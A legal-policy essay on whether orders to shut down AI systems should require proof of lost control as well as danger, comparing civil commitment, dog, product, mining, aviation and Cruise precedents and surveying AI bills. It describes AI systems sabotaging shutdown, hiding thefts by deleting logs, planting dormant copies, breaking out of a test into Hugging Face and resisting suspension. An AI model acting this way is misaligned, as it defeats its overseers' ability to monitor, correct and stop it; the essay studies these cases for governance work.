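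Operator control and a system's self-control overlap in obedience, since a reliable system follows instructions, including a command to stop. Roman Yampolskiy, whose scheme Uuk and colleagues cite, calls obedience to direct orders "explicit control" and argues that nobody can have it completely. For the purposes of a shutdown law, however, a system would need to obey only a few commands, above all the command to stop.

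An operator may not need the system's obedience even for that. Perez explains that when a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and a separate program with the account's password sends the email. This program is ordinary software, so the operator can revoke the password, close the account or cut the connection, whatever the model outputs. Some models have sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in tests, but their output has an effect only if a program carries it out. The operator has less control when others hold the permissions. If the email account belongs to a customer and the servers belong to a cloud company, it may take several parties to stop the system for good.

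Confirmation that no copy is running is the hardest to get, because it means proving a negative. Gruetzemacher treats containing a system and neutralising the threat as separate steps for this reason. A system working against its operators may have installed dormant copies on other devices, and these could restart once the restrictions ease. A company can be fairly confident that no copy is running if it has kept the weights on its own machines and logged every transfer, but not if the weights have leaked. It would be odd to call a model shut down while a copy was still running, and the Code's fuller wording lists self-replication among the possible sources of the risk.

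### Five cases

The following cases are hypothetical. In each, the official wants an order and the question is what she could prove.

| Case | Danger | Operator control | System self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses an obedient system | Yes | Yes, once the operator knows | Yes |
| An agent strays inside a sealed test | Little, while the seal holds | Yes | No |
| A delivery firm won't stop a scheduler that breaks the rules | Yes | Yes, but unused | No |
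| Strangers run copies of published weights | Yes | Only over each copy separately | Yes |
| A purchasing agent stops on command but hides its thefts | Yes | Partial | No |

Suppose a fraudster buys an ordinary subscription and has the system write to pensioners, posing as their grandchildren. Each letter looks harmless by itself, so the system breaks no rule by writing it. The operator can close the account in seconds once it learns of the fraud. All of the danger comes from the customer. However many pensioners lost their savings, an official could not prove that either the operator or the system had lost control.

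In the sealed test, engineers have told an agent to tidy some files, but it keeps trying to reach the internet instead. It runs on a computer with no outside connection, and the engineers are watching and can cut the power. There is little danger because the agent has limited affordances and permissions, which are Stix and colleagues' terms for the resources a system can reach and what it is authorised to do with them. They recommend restricting both now, since researchers still know too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. But the agent is harmless only while the test stays sealed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face also began inside a test.

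The delivery firm's scheduler has instructions to respect drivers' legal rest periods, but it has begun to shorten them and falsify the records. The managers know this and could quickly switch it off, but they leave it running because deliveries are up. The firm still has operator control, because control is an ability, but drivers and other road users get no benefit from it unless the firm uses it. Perez gives a comparable example from aviation, where pilots must abandon the landing and go around if their approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3 per cent of such cases. Sometimes the managers' refusal to act also hides the fact that people below them can't. Chin and colleagues point out that a company contains smaller groups and individuals with goals of their own, and an engineer who wants to stop the scheduler may have no authority to do it.

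The published weights belong to a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its developer regrets the release, but strangers already have copies on their own machines. Each copy does what its user asks, and each user can switch off his own copy, but nobody can switch off all of them. Control has not been lost under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, because every copy is under somebody's control, but it arguably has been under the Code's, because nobody can reliably shut down the model as a whole. The nuclear industry offers a closer parallel than aviation. Stix and colleagues found that "loss of control" there can refer to a licensed radioactive source that has gone missing, even if the material is doing nothing unusual.

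The purchasing agent halts within a second whenever anyone tells it to. Between commands, it pays small sums into an account that nobody approved and deletes the entries from its log. The company can command the agent, count on it to stop, and cut off its bank access if it ever doesn't. But the company does not know what the agent is doing and has no trustworthy records that could rule out a second copy. In Chin and colleagues' terms, intervention works but sensing has failed. If the official asked for a demonstration of the off switch, the company could in good faith give a flawless one that revealed none of this.

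### Whether the reason for the human rule carries over

*Crane* requires proof of lost control to protect a person's liberty and to keep commitment separate from punishment. Neither purpose applies to a thing. A scheduling agent has no liberty to lose when someone switches it off, and no state can punish it twice for the same crime. But the operator loses income and the use of its property, and users lose a service that some of them, such as a hospital, may need that night.

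Those interests deserve protection, but protecting them doesn't obviously require a control element. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models because someone had found a way around their safeguards. According to Perez, the company objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a fair and transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A company can make all of these arguments under a law that requires proof of danger alone.

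The part of the rationale of *Crane* that might apply to AI systems is that threats of punishment do not protect the public from someone who cannot heed them. With AI systems, the law threatens the operator. A fine can persuade the delivery firm to fix its scheduler because the firm is able to do so. The same fine would achieve nothing against the developer that published its weights, because it cannot recall the copies. The rationale therefore fits operator control better, even though self-control more closely resembles a human will.

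Even there, the comparison with commitment is imperfect. Committing a man replaces his control over his own conduct with the state's, whereas an order to stop a system usually relies on the operator's control and backs the instruction with a penalty. The delivery firm is the ideal recipient of such an order. If the official had to prove that the firm had lost control, she could order it to stop the scheduler only once the firm was less able to comply. Loss of operator control is more useful as evidence that an order to the operator won't be enough, and that the state may have to turn to someone else, such as the company that supplies the computing power.

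### If some systems were persons

All of this assumes that an AI system has no interests of its own. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's observation that self-control is usually good but control over others may not be, slavery being the plainest example. If some systems were persons, a government that stopped one would have to justify doing so to the system as well as to its operator.

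In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) work out what American law could do in that situation. They do not think that current language models are persons, and they do not advocate building systems that would be. They are responding to Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who fear that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Corporations are legal persons, but they pose no difficulty because the state creates them and can dissolve them. The hard case is a "natural" person, whose rights the state recognises and cannot revoke. To qualify, a system might need to reason, govern itself, keep a lasting identity and perhaps have feelings. It might also need to be robustly inclined to act morally and able to keep promises.

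Their solution relies on distinguishing an off-switch, which suspends a system while preserving its weights and current state, from a kill-switch, which destroys it. They suppose that an AI person would have a fundamental right to continue existing. Suspension would leave that right intact and restrict only the system's liberty, as quarantine and pre-trial detention restrict a human's. They compare it to dreamless sleep without ageing. Storage on this scale is also feasible, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists.

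Under the procedure, a trusted AI system that is not itself a person would monitor the AI persons and quickly suspend any that met published indicators of risk. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous goals they detected in themselves. A board of humans and AI persons would then hold a hearing. Because the suspended system would be unconscious, a representative it had chosen in advance would normally speak for it. The board would either restore the system or keep it inactive, subject to appeal and regular review. At each review, the government might have to justify continuing the suspension and show that no new technique could correct the system without harming its autonomy. A system that had already done serious harm would get a trial with a higher burden of proof, and the penalty could be deletion.

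Alexander and Simon use *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. In that case, the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. They concede that acting on predictions may be the most controversial part of their plan, and they cite *Hendricks* as one precedent for laws that confine people because of future risk. But *Hendricks* also relied on the person's difficulty controlling their behavior, and *Crane* made that requirement explicit. Under Alexander and Simon's plan, a system that meets the risk indicators goes into quarantine whether or not it can control itself.

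That omission is awkward when the system qualified as a person partly because it could keep promises and answer for its actions. On *Crane*'s reasoning, the state should let such a person choose whether to obey the law, and punish it only for breaking it. If AI persons ever existed, system self-control would be the right control element for them, for the same reason as with human beings.

A defender of the plan could reply that a pause harms the system so little that it should be compared to quarantine, which requires no proof of lost control. That reply is persuasive for a pause of a few days but weaker for long suspensions. A system that is restarted after five years has lost that time, and with it the chance to keep promises it had made to people who have since died. Alexander and Simon want regular reviews because they acknowledge that a suspension that becomes permanent amounts to deletion,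 but reviews have not prevented very long confinement under the sexually violent predator laws. A board might also face blame for a catastrophe if it wrongly releases a dangerous system, whereas only the representative is likely to complain if it wrongly keeps a harmless one switched off.

It's also unclear who the person would be. One language model may run as a vast number of short-lived, overlapping instances, and Alexander and Simon accept that nobody has settled how to count them. They expect identity to be easier to establish for a robot that does all its thinking on its own hardware and that nobody can back up. If an official suspended one instance of a model in a data centre, they would not know whether they had stopped the dangerous person or a different instance of the same model.

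The plan partly answers Bengio and the other critics, because a system would be suspended before its hearing. Alexander and Simon add that a credible guarantee of revival could make a capable system less inclined to resist, because it would lose less by being switched off. This would work only if the system believed the guarantee and preferred a pause to the risks of fighting. They also say that a system that is essentially impossible to align would probably not qualify as a person. It would get no guarantee, and they presume it would resist. So the guarantee could help with a system that qualified and later became dangerous, but not with one that was dangerous from the start.

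## Orders against dangerous animals, products and vehicles

Unless AI systems turn out to be persons, an order to stop one is more like an order against a dangerous dog or a faulty aircraft than like committing a human being. A dog's owner or an aircraft's operator may be able to control it, and lawmakers have had to decide whether that control should prevent an order.

### Dogs that are dangerous and not kept under proper control

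The nearest precedent for a test with two elements is section 2 of the UK's *Dogs Act 1871*, which is still in force. It allows a magistrates' court to hear a complaint that a dog is "dangerous, and not kept under proper control". If it appears to the court that "such dog is dangerous", the court may order the owner to keep the dog under proper control or order the dog destroyed.

The complaint must allege that the dog is dangerous and not kept under proper control, but read literally, the statute requires the court to find only that it is dangerous. An owner could answer that the statute's phrase "such dog" means the dog described in the complaint, so the court must find both. Practical guides tend to describe the law that way. *Dogs Not Kept Under Proper Control*, by the solicitors Wheldon Law, describes cases against owners whose dogs are both dangerous and poorly controlled. *Dogs Act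 1871*, a guide by the campaign group Deed Not Breed, adds that a dog neither on a lead nor muzzled generally counts as not under proper control.

The literal reading, which requires the court to find only that the dog is dangerous, fits the text better, since Parliament mentioned control when it described the complaint but not when it described what the court must find. The difference matters if an owner buys a muzzle the day after his dog bites someone and has the dog under control by the hearing. If danger is enough, the court can still order him to keep using the muzzle. If the court must also find a present lack of control, he can avoid the order and then stop using it.

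In 1991 Parliament confirmed that a court may make an order under the *Dogs Act 1871* even if the dog has never injured anyone, and that the order may specify a muzzle, a lead, places the dog must avoid, or neutering. The proceedings are civil, so according to Wheldon Law the court cannot punish the owner for what has already happened. Owners can be punished for disobeying the order, and the Act originally set a fine of up to twenty shillings for each day they did so.

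The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* added criminal offences and prohibited people from having dogs of types bred for fighting. A 1997 amendment let courts make a *contingent destruction order*. As DDA Watch's *Dangerous Dogs Law* explains, this order requires the owner to keep the dog under proper control, often with conditions such as a lead and muzzle in public, and the dog is destroyed only if the owner fails to do so. If the dog has injured someone, the court must order its destruction unless satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public.

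A contingent destruction order is much like a containment order paired with a conditional shutdown order. The danger justifies containment, and a later loss of control brings the shutdown order into effect. A government could treat an AI agent the same way by ordering its operator to keep it off the internet and to shut it down if it gets back on.

### Hazardous products and mines

American consumer product law requires proof only that a product is dangerous. The U.S. Code defines an "imminently hazardous consumer product" as one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe personal injury. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can sue the manufacturer, distributor or retailer in federal district court, or sue the product itself to have it seized. A judge decides whether the product meets the definition and may order a public warning, a recall, repairs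 or refunds.

Control is hardly relevant to orders against products, because the manufacturer no longer has the product. If a space heater catches fire, thousands of identical heaters may be in people's homes, and nobody would expect the Commission to prove that the manufacturer had lost control of them. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position.

The manufacturer has mainly procedural protections. It can contest the danger before the judge and offer a repair. The statute sets no separate procedure for lifting an order, so the manufacturer has to persuade the court to lift it. The Commission can generally order a recall without going to court only after an administrative hearing. In most cases it therefore tries to negotiate voluntary measures first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018).

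When a mine inspector finds an imminent danger, the U.S. Code requires her to order the operator to clear the affected area and keep nearly everyone out until an inspector determines that the danger and its causes are gone. She doesn't need a judge's approval. The operator has 30 days to ask an independent commission to cancel the order. Neither the commission nor a court may suspend the order in the meantime.

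Control does matter under the mining law, but as part of the definition of danger. Under the U.S. Code, a danger is imminent if one could reasonably expect it to kill or seriously injure someone "before such condition or practice can be abated". Operators have used those words to argue that their own precautions rule out an order. In one case, debris had raised the floor of a passageway towards two loose roof bolts, which could have struck people passing through. The company said the danger was not imminent because it had withdrawn its miners until it could fix the problem. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1974) sided with the government. That seems right, because a company that withdraws its miners voluntarily can send them back whenever it likes, whereas an order keeps them out until an inspector is satisfied.

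Another company won on similar facts. When an inspector arrived at the Golden Eagle Mine in Colorado in June 1990, a foreman had already measured methane above 1.5 per cent, pulled out the crew and posted the entrance to keep them out. A mechanic was on his way to cut the power. The inspector measured 1.7 per cent himself and issued an imminent-danger order anyway, because he thought the regulations obliged him to. In *Wyoming Fuel Company* (1991), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) cancelled the order, partly because mining had stopped, the miners were out and the power was going off.

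This decision gives only limited support to the idea that good control defeats an order. Methane explodes at concentrations between 5 and 15 per cent, and the inspector found nothing close to that. The government did not contest the finding that there was no imminent danger, but argued that 1.5 per cent methane automatically justified the order. The Commission replied that the methane rule puts the duty to withdraw miners on the operator, and that inspectors have other powers if the operator fails to comply.

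Congress required something much closer to proof of lost control only for dangers that are not yet imminent, when there is time to investigate. The inspector must find that existing technology cannot effectively abate the condition and that nobody can give reasonable assurance that continued mining won't make the danger imminent. These findings lead to a notice and a further investigation, with a public hearing if an interested party requests one, before the government can order the miners out.

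The FMSHRC has also stopped inspectors from using the fast procedure for less immediate dangers. In *Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), it cancelled an imminent-danger order because the government had not proved that a visibility problem was an impending threat rather than a serious hazard that might eventually hurt someone.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation law gives the official the most discretion. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may issue an immediate order without notice, under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, when he "is of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety that requires immediate action. He must then begin a proceeding about the emergency at once.

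The FAA used this power on 13 March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX, and anyone else from flying it in the United States. Wreckage from the second crash showed how the aircraft was configured just after take-off, and newly refined satellite data showed its flight path. Together, this preliminary evidence suggested "some similarities" with the first crash. The FAA claimed only that a shared cause was possible and needed investigation.

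The FAA also made no finding about whether American pilots could control the aircraft they were flying. Even an airline with a spotless record and well-trained crews had to ground its MAX fleet. But the FAA let aircraft already in the air finish their journeys, and airlines could get permits to fly without passengers to a storage base or for repairs and testing.

The order had no end date, but the FAA undertook to lift it once it was no longer needed to address the emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. The FAA lifted the order after twenty months, because it had approved an amended design that addressed the crashes' common cause (*Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, 2020). Each existing American aircraft needed corrective work before it could fly again, and operators had to complete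 new pilot training. Perez traces the crashes to a flaw in how flight-control software interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so restoring the pilots' control was part of making the aircraft safe. The FAA considered this when deciding what would end the grounding, but it did not need proof that pilots had lost control before ordering it.

### The suspension of Cruise's driverless cars

California's order against Cruise, a driverless taxi company, is a closer precedent because it stopped an automated system. On 2 October 2023, an unknown driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles described these events in its *Order of Suspension* (2023),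 issued three weeks later.

The DMV gave two grounds for suspending Cruise's permit to run a commercial service. The first was that, based on their performance, the vehicles were not safe for public operation. The car's second movement had increased the risk of further injury, and the DMV inferred that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian was involved. The second was misrepresentation. According to the DMV, Cruise met DMV officials the day after the collision and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped, without disclosing that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

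The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two further grounds for that suspension: that the company's acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public, and that the safety of people on the road required immediate action.

Loss of control was not among the four grounds, and it would be difficult to prove on these facts. The order describes the second movement as a pullover manoeuvre and does not state that the car departed from its instructions. Its software may have been meant to pull over after a collision. If so, the car was following its instructions, and the danger was that they did not suit a road with a woman under the car. The order also does not state whether Cruise's staff could have halted the car remotely. Even with a perfect remote stop, they would have had only a few seconds to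 notice what was happening and use it. If the DMV had needed to prove lost control, it might have had to leave the cars on the road while it argued about what the software was instructed to do.

The DMV did take human control into account in deciding what to prohibit. It left Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so the same technology could stay on the road as long as someone in the car could take over. The DMV did not explain the distinction, but a safety driver is an obvious safeguard against software that cannot detect when the car should stay still.

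Misrepresentation is worth having as a separate ground because a regulator depends on the operator for most of its evidence. The DMV said the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the vehicles effectively and in time. An AI company that claims it can stop its system at any moment also asks an official to rely on the company's own records. If it shows her an edited log, she has good reason to discount the rest of its evidence, even if the off switch works.

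Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the DMV then had to hold it within 21 days. The suspension stayed in force in the meantime. It had no fixed end date, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies to get its permits back.

### The drilling moratorium that failed in court

A law that requires proof only of danger still limits what officials can stop. In 2010, after the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the Department of the Interior prohibited deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts how a federal district court blocked the order in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The court objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. It wanted reasons for that assumption and did not accept precaution as an adequate substitute.

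The MAX grounding also covered a whole class, and the FAA knew even less about the cause when it acted. But the aircraft shared nearly identical design features, so a fault in two of them might well be present in all. Oil rigs may have different equipment and crews, so a failure on one is weaker evidence about another. Copies of an AI model are like the aircraft because they have the same weights, but the systems that companies build on them may be more like the rigs. Misbehavior by an agent with access to a bank's payment system may justify an order against similar agents, but it is a weaker reason to stop a homework tutor built on the same model.

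After the drillers won an injunction, the department withdrew the moratorium and issued another to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but in 2013 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed that finding because the injunction had covered only the first order. By then the stop had been expensive. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A right to challenge an order is worth much less if the official can reissue it the next day, and the same would be true under a law that required proof of lost control.

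### Where control comes in

In an emergency, none of these American laws requires the official to prove lost control as a separate element. Control has more influence on which order she makes. The best example is the federal recall of about two million Teslas in December 2023 over their Autosteer steering feature. Perez notes that the recall was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and that no car had to leave the road. This milder remedy was possible because Tesla could update every affected car remotely. A manufacturer without that ability might have had to tell owners to stop using the feature until they could visit a garage.

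This suggests a better use for an AI company's claim that it can stop its system at any time. The company could offer its control as a reason for a milder order, such as one that removes a tool or requires a person to approve each payment. If the official accepts, the company has to keep exercising the control it says it has. A law that treated the claim as a complete defence would impose no such duty, so the company could relax its supervision once the official left.

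Stopping something dangerous can also leave it out of control. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, setting too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. As Perez describes, Canadian regulators responded with orders on how crews must secure a train after it stops. An order to shut down an AI agent could need similar instructions if the agent is balancing an electricity grid or has jobs running on other machines.

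Keepers can most often use evidence of control to get an order lifted. Cruise had to show that it had corrected its deficiencies, and the airlines had to modify their aircraft and train their pilots. Some laws specify more clearly than others what the keeper must do. The U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* requires an emergency order against a railway to set out the standards and procedures for obtaining relief, whereas in the original MAX order the FAA said only that it would act when the prohibition was no longer necessary. The railway approach would suit AI systems, because an operator can't easily prove that it has regained control if nobody has specified which tests it has to pass.

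Someone who wants proof of lost control before any order can point to the slower procedure for mines, and perhaps to the Dogs Act if "such dog" means one that is both dangerous and not kept under proper control. The mining example is stronger because Congress spelled out the requirement in full. But Congress also let inspectors skip it when miners might die before anyone could fix the problem. The example therefore supports requiring proof that a danger can't be controlled before a slow order against a distant danger, but counts against requiring it in an emergency.

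## What AI laws, bills and orders require before a system is stopped

None of the main AI laws and bills, as they stood in early December 2026, requires an official to prove both grave danger and lost control before ordering a system stopped. Under most of the laws that allow a stop, danger alone is enough. Two American proposals would allow a stop for either danger or lost control. The only provisions that combine the two require a company to file a report.

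None of the laws, bills or orders in the table below makes lost control the only ground for stopping a system. In the table, "danger" includes both serious harm that has already happened and harm that an official predicts.

| Law, bill or order | What someone must find | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 82 | A high-risk system presents a risk although it complies with the Act | Danger alone | Enacted |
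| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules | Danger and a breach | Enacted |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A shutdown is necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body | Danger alone | In force |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | A serious incident has happened, or an older system risks serious harm | Danger alone | In force |
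| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A threat to national security | Danger alone | Access restored by 1 July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four kinds of incident has happened | Either | In a House committee |
| California's November recommendations | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of lost human control | Either | No legislation yet |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Both, but only for a report | Enacted; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

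### Which laws can stop a running system

A trigger is only one part of a power to stop. Perez analyses stops along four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are what can be interrupted, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects. *Interruption authority* is who may order the stop and how others can contest it. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies stopping, and *epistemic standing* is whose knowledge counts as evidence. Almost all of these are open to dispute with an AI agent, whereas an escalator's red button is simple because anyone can see that someone has fallen and anyone may press it.

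A control element would be part of the trigger for a stop, but it would work only if the law also dealt sensibly with standing. In almost every instrument Perez examined, the information used to justify a stop comes from the company that would have to obey the order. Aviation and rail regulators also depend on companies' data, but they have ways to test it, including investigators who are independent of both manufacturer and airline. An official who had to prove that an operator had lost control, using only information from that operator, would rarely succeed unless the operator admitted it.

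Perez found binding requirements about stopping in seven instruments: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to one company's use of a system. Under the California act, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. This requirement doesn't depend on danger or loss of control, and the system keeps running for everyone else. The Chinese rules mainly target illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct it.

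Perez counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out vehicle codes, for example, so a power like the one California used against Cruise would not appear in his survey. His finding that there is little law on stopping AI systems therefore applies only to AI-specific law. Officials also have older powers, and the US government used one of them in June 2026 to bring about the largest shutdown of AI models described in this literature so far.

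### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The bill text published by the House of Representatives lists four kinds of "covered incident":

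1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
3. the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. a loss-of-control scenario.

The last of these is the pursuit of a goal the developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering safety restrictions. The bill's other examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, and gaining unauthorised access to the system's own weights.

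Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The other three concern control, and someone could prove them without showing that the system was dangerous, so either harm or lost control is enough under the bill. The control at issue is mostly the system's self-control. Sabotage of a shutdown instruction comes closest to a loss of operator control, but it would be a covered incident even if the operator cut the power a minute later. The bill also doesn't specify who must do the sabotage, so an employee who blocked a shutdown might trigger the first kind of incident. That omission may be deliberate, because the third kind requires the system itself to do the concealing.

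The second kind combines grave harm with unintended conduct, but "unintended" covers more than lost control. A developer does not intend its model to help a poisoner, even if the model does exactly what the poisoner asks. If ten people died as a result, the department could plausibly call the model's conduct unintended without claiming that anyone had lost control of it.

These differences appear in some of the hypothetical cases discussed earlier, supposing the companies were large enough. The purchasing agent that deletes its thefts from the log is covered however small the sums, because it conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The fraudster's obedient system is covered only if the pensioners' losses reach $100 million and the fraud counts as the system's unintended conduct. The office assistant that rewrites its own settings but can reach only the meeting-room calendar could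 be in a loss-of-control scenario, and it would be up to the department not to overreact.

The bill requires any order to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The department might therefore require the operator of the office assistant to fix the settings, and the operator of a system that had attacked a hospital to shut it down.

To issue an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A prediction that one will occur is not enough. For example, a company's engineers might discover that a model already on sale can disable a power grid, and that several customers are trying to make it do so. If the model had not concealed anything or disobeyed anyone, the Secretary could not issue an order until the damage was done. The bill sets no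 standard of proof for determining that a covered incident has occurred.

A company that received an order would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition left unanswered would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. As Perez points out, the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting the system. An operator that regained control within an hour would have no specified way to get the order lifted on that basis.

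#### Where "credible risk" applies

The bill does contain a forward-looking test, evidence of a "credible risk" of a covered incident, in its rulemaking provisions. The Secretary would make rules about what operators must be *able* to do, such as stop inference or cut off users, and must consider requiring them to be capable of graduated measures that would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk. An operator might therefore have to be ready to throttle its system before anything had gone wrong, but the section on emergency orders does not let the Secretary order it to do so on the same evidence.

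Danger alone does not meet the bill's test, though public descriptions of the bill tend to suggest that it does. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to order the shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". In the same release, Brad Carson, whose organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes a power to act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of such harm.

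One requirement leaves room for a broader reading. Operators would have to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident. A court might infer a duty to act on the Secretary's warning, because it would be strange if the operator could ignore it. Even then, the duty would apply to particular users and not the whole system.

#### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack

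Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, and they presented it as a response in their announcement. But under the bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means testing a system by attacking or provoking it to find its flaws. Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack served as a warning but would not necessarily have triggered the law.

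The department could argue that what happened at Hugging Face occurred outside the test, even though it began inside. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" does not have to take place in a controlled environment, and that the agents were still working on the evaluation when they did the damage. It might even deny that there was a loss-of-control scenario. By its own account, as reported by Anadolu Agency, the models were pursuing a narrowly defined testing objective, so OpenAI had arguably set their goal, though not the means they used.

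A second obstacle is that the bill covers technology a company offers to third parties and earns money from. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. Anadolu Agency names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing. The bill's definitions fit the second model badly because an unreleased model has no customers or revenue.

So the department might win, but only by persuading a court to read the exclusion narrowly. This makes the law weak when applied to the incident that prompted it. Excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove most of the doubt about the first obstacle.

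Lieu wanted the House to pass the bill before the new Congress convenes in January. If it doesn't become law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The European Union's thresholds

The EU AI Act has several provisions on stopping an AI system, each with its own threshold. Most concern *high-risk* systems, which include some used in medicine, employment and education. Not all of the rules for high-risk systems apply yet. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

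Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the person overseeing the system halt it in a safe state. The article sets no threshold for stopping the system, and the Act doesn't define a safe state. Perez observes that the Act also gives no public authority power over the button.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk. This threshold is low and concerns only danger. A hospital that suspects its triage software is missing strokes must stop using it, even if doctors can override every decision the software makes. But the hospital itself decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk, which Perez calls a self-judging trigger. Perez adds that the deployer depends on instructions the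 provider wrote and cannot inspect the model itself.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national regulators must act when a system presents a risk and their evaluation finds that it breaks the Act's rules. They must require the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the regulator must act itself. The test requires illegality as well as danger, but not loss of control. A company could have complete control over a system and still break the rules, for instance by training it on badly chosen data.

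Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the regulator must require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to remove that risk. The company's control can matter, because an operator that can reliably confine its system to safe tasks may be able to remove the risk without withdrawing the system. Control played the same role in most of the laws on mines, cars and aircraft, where it affected the remedy more than the regulator's power to act.

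Both articles concern whether a product may be on the market, and neither is written as a power to switch off a machine. They apply to running systems only because the Act's definition of a recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling its use.

Article 93 covers general-purpose models, the kind behind services like ChatGPT. The European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model if the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. This is the loosest threshold in the Act, and it does not mention control. Although the Act calls this a request, a provider that refuses may face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

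Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable. Loss of control is one of the risks they must assess, so a signatory may have to withdraw a model because people might lose the ability to shut it down, even while they can still do so.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order of June 2026 was based on danger alone, and that danger came from people misusing a system that worked as its operator intended. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

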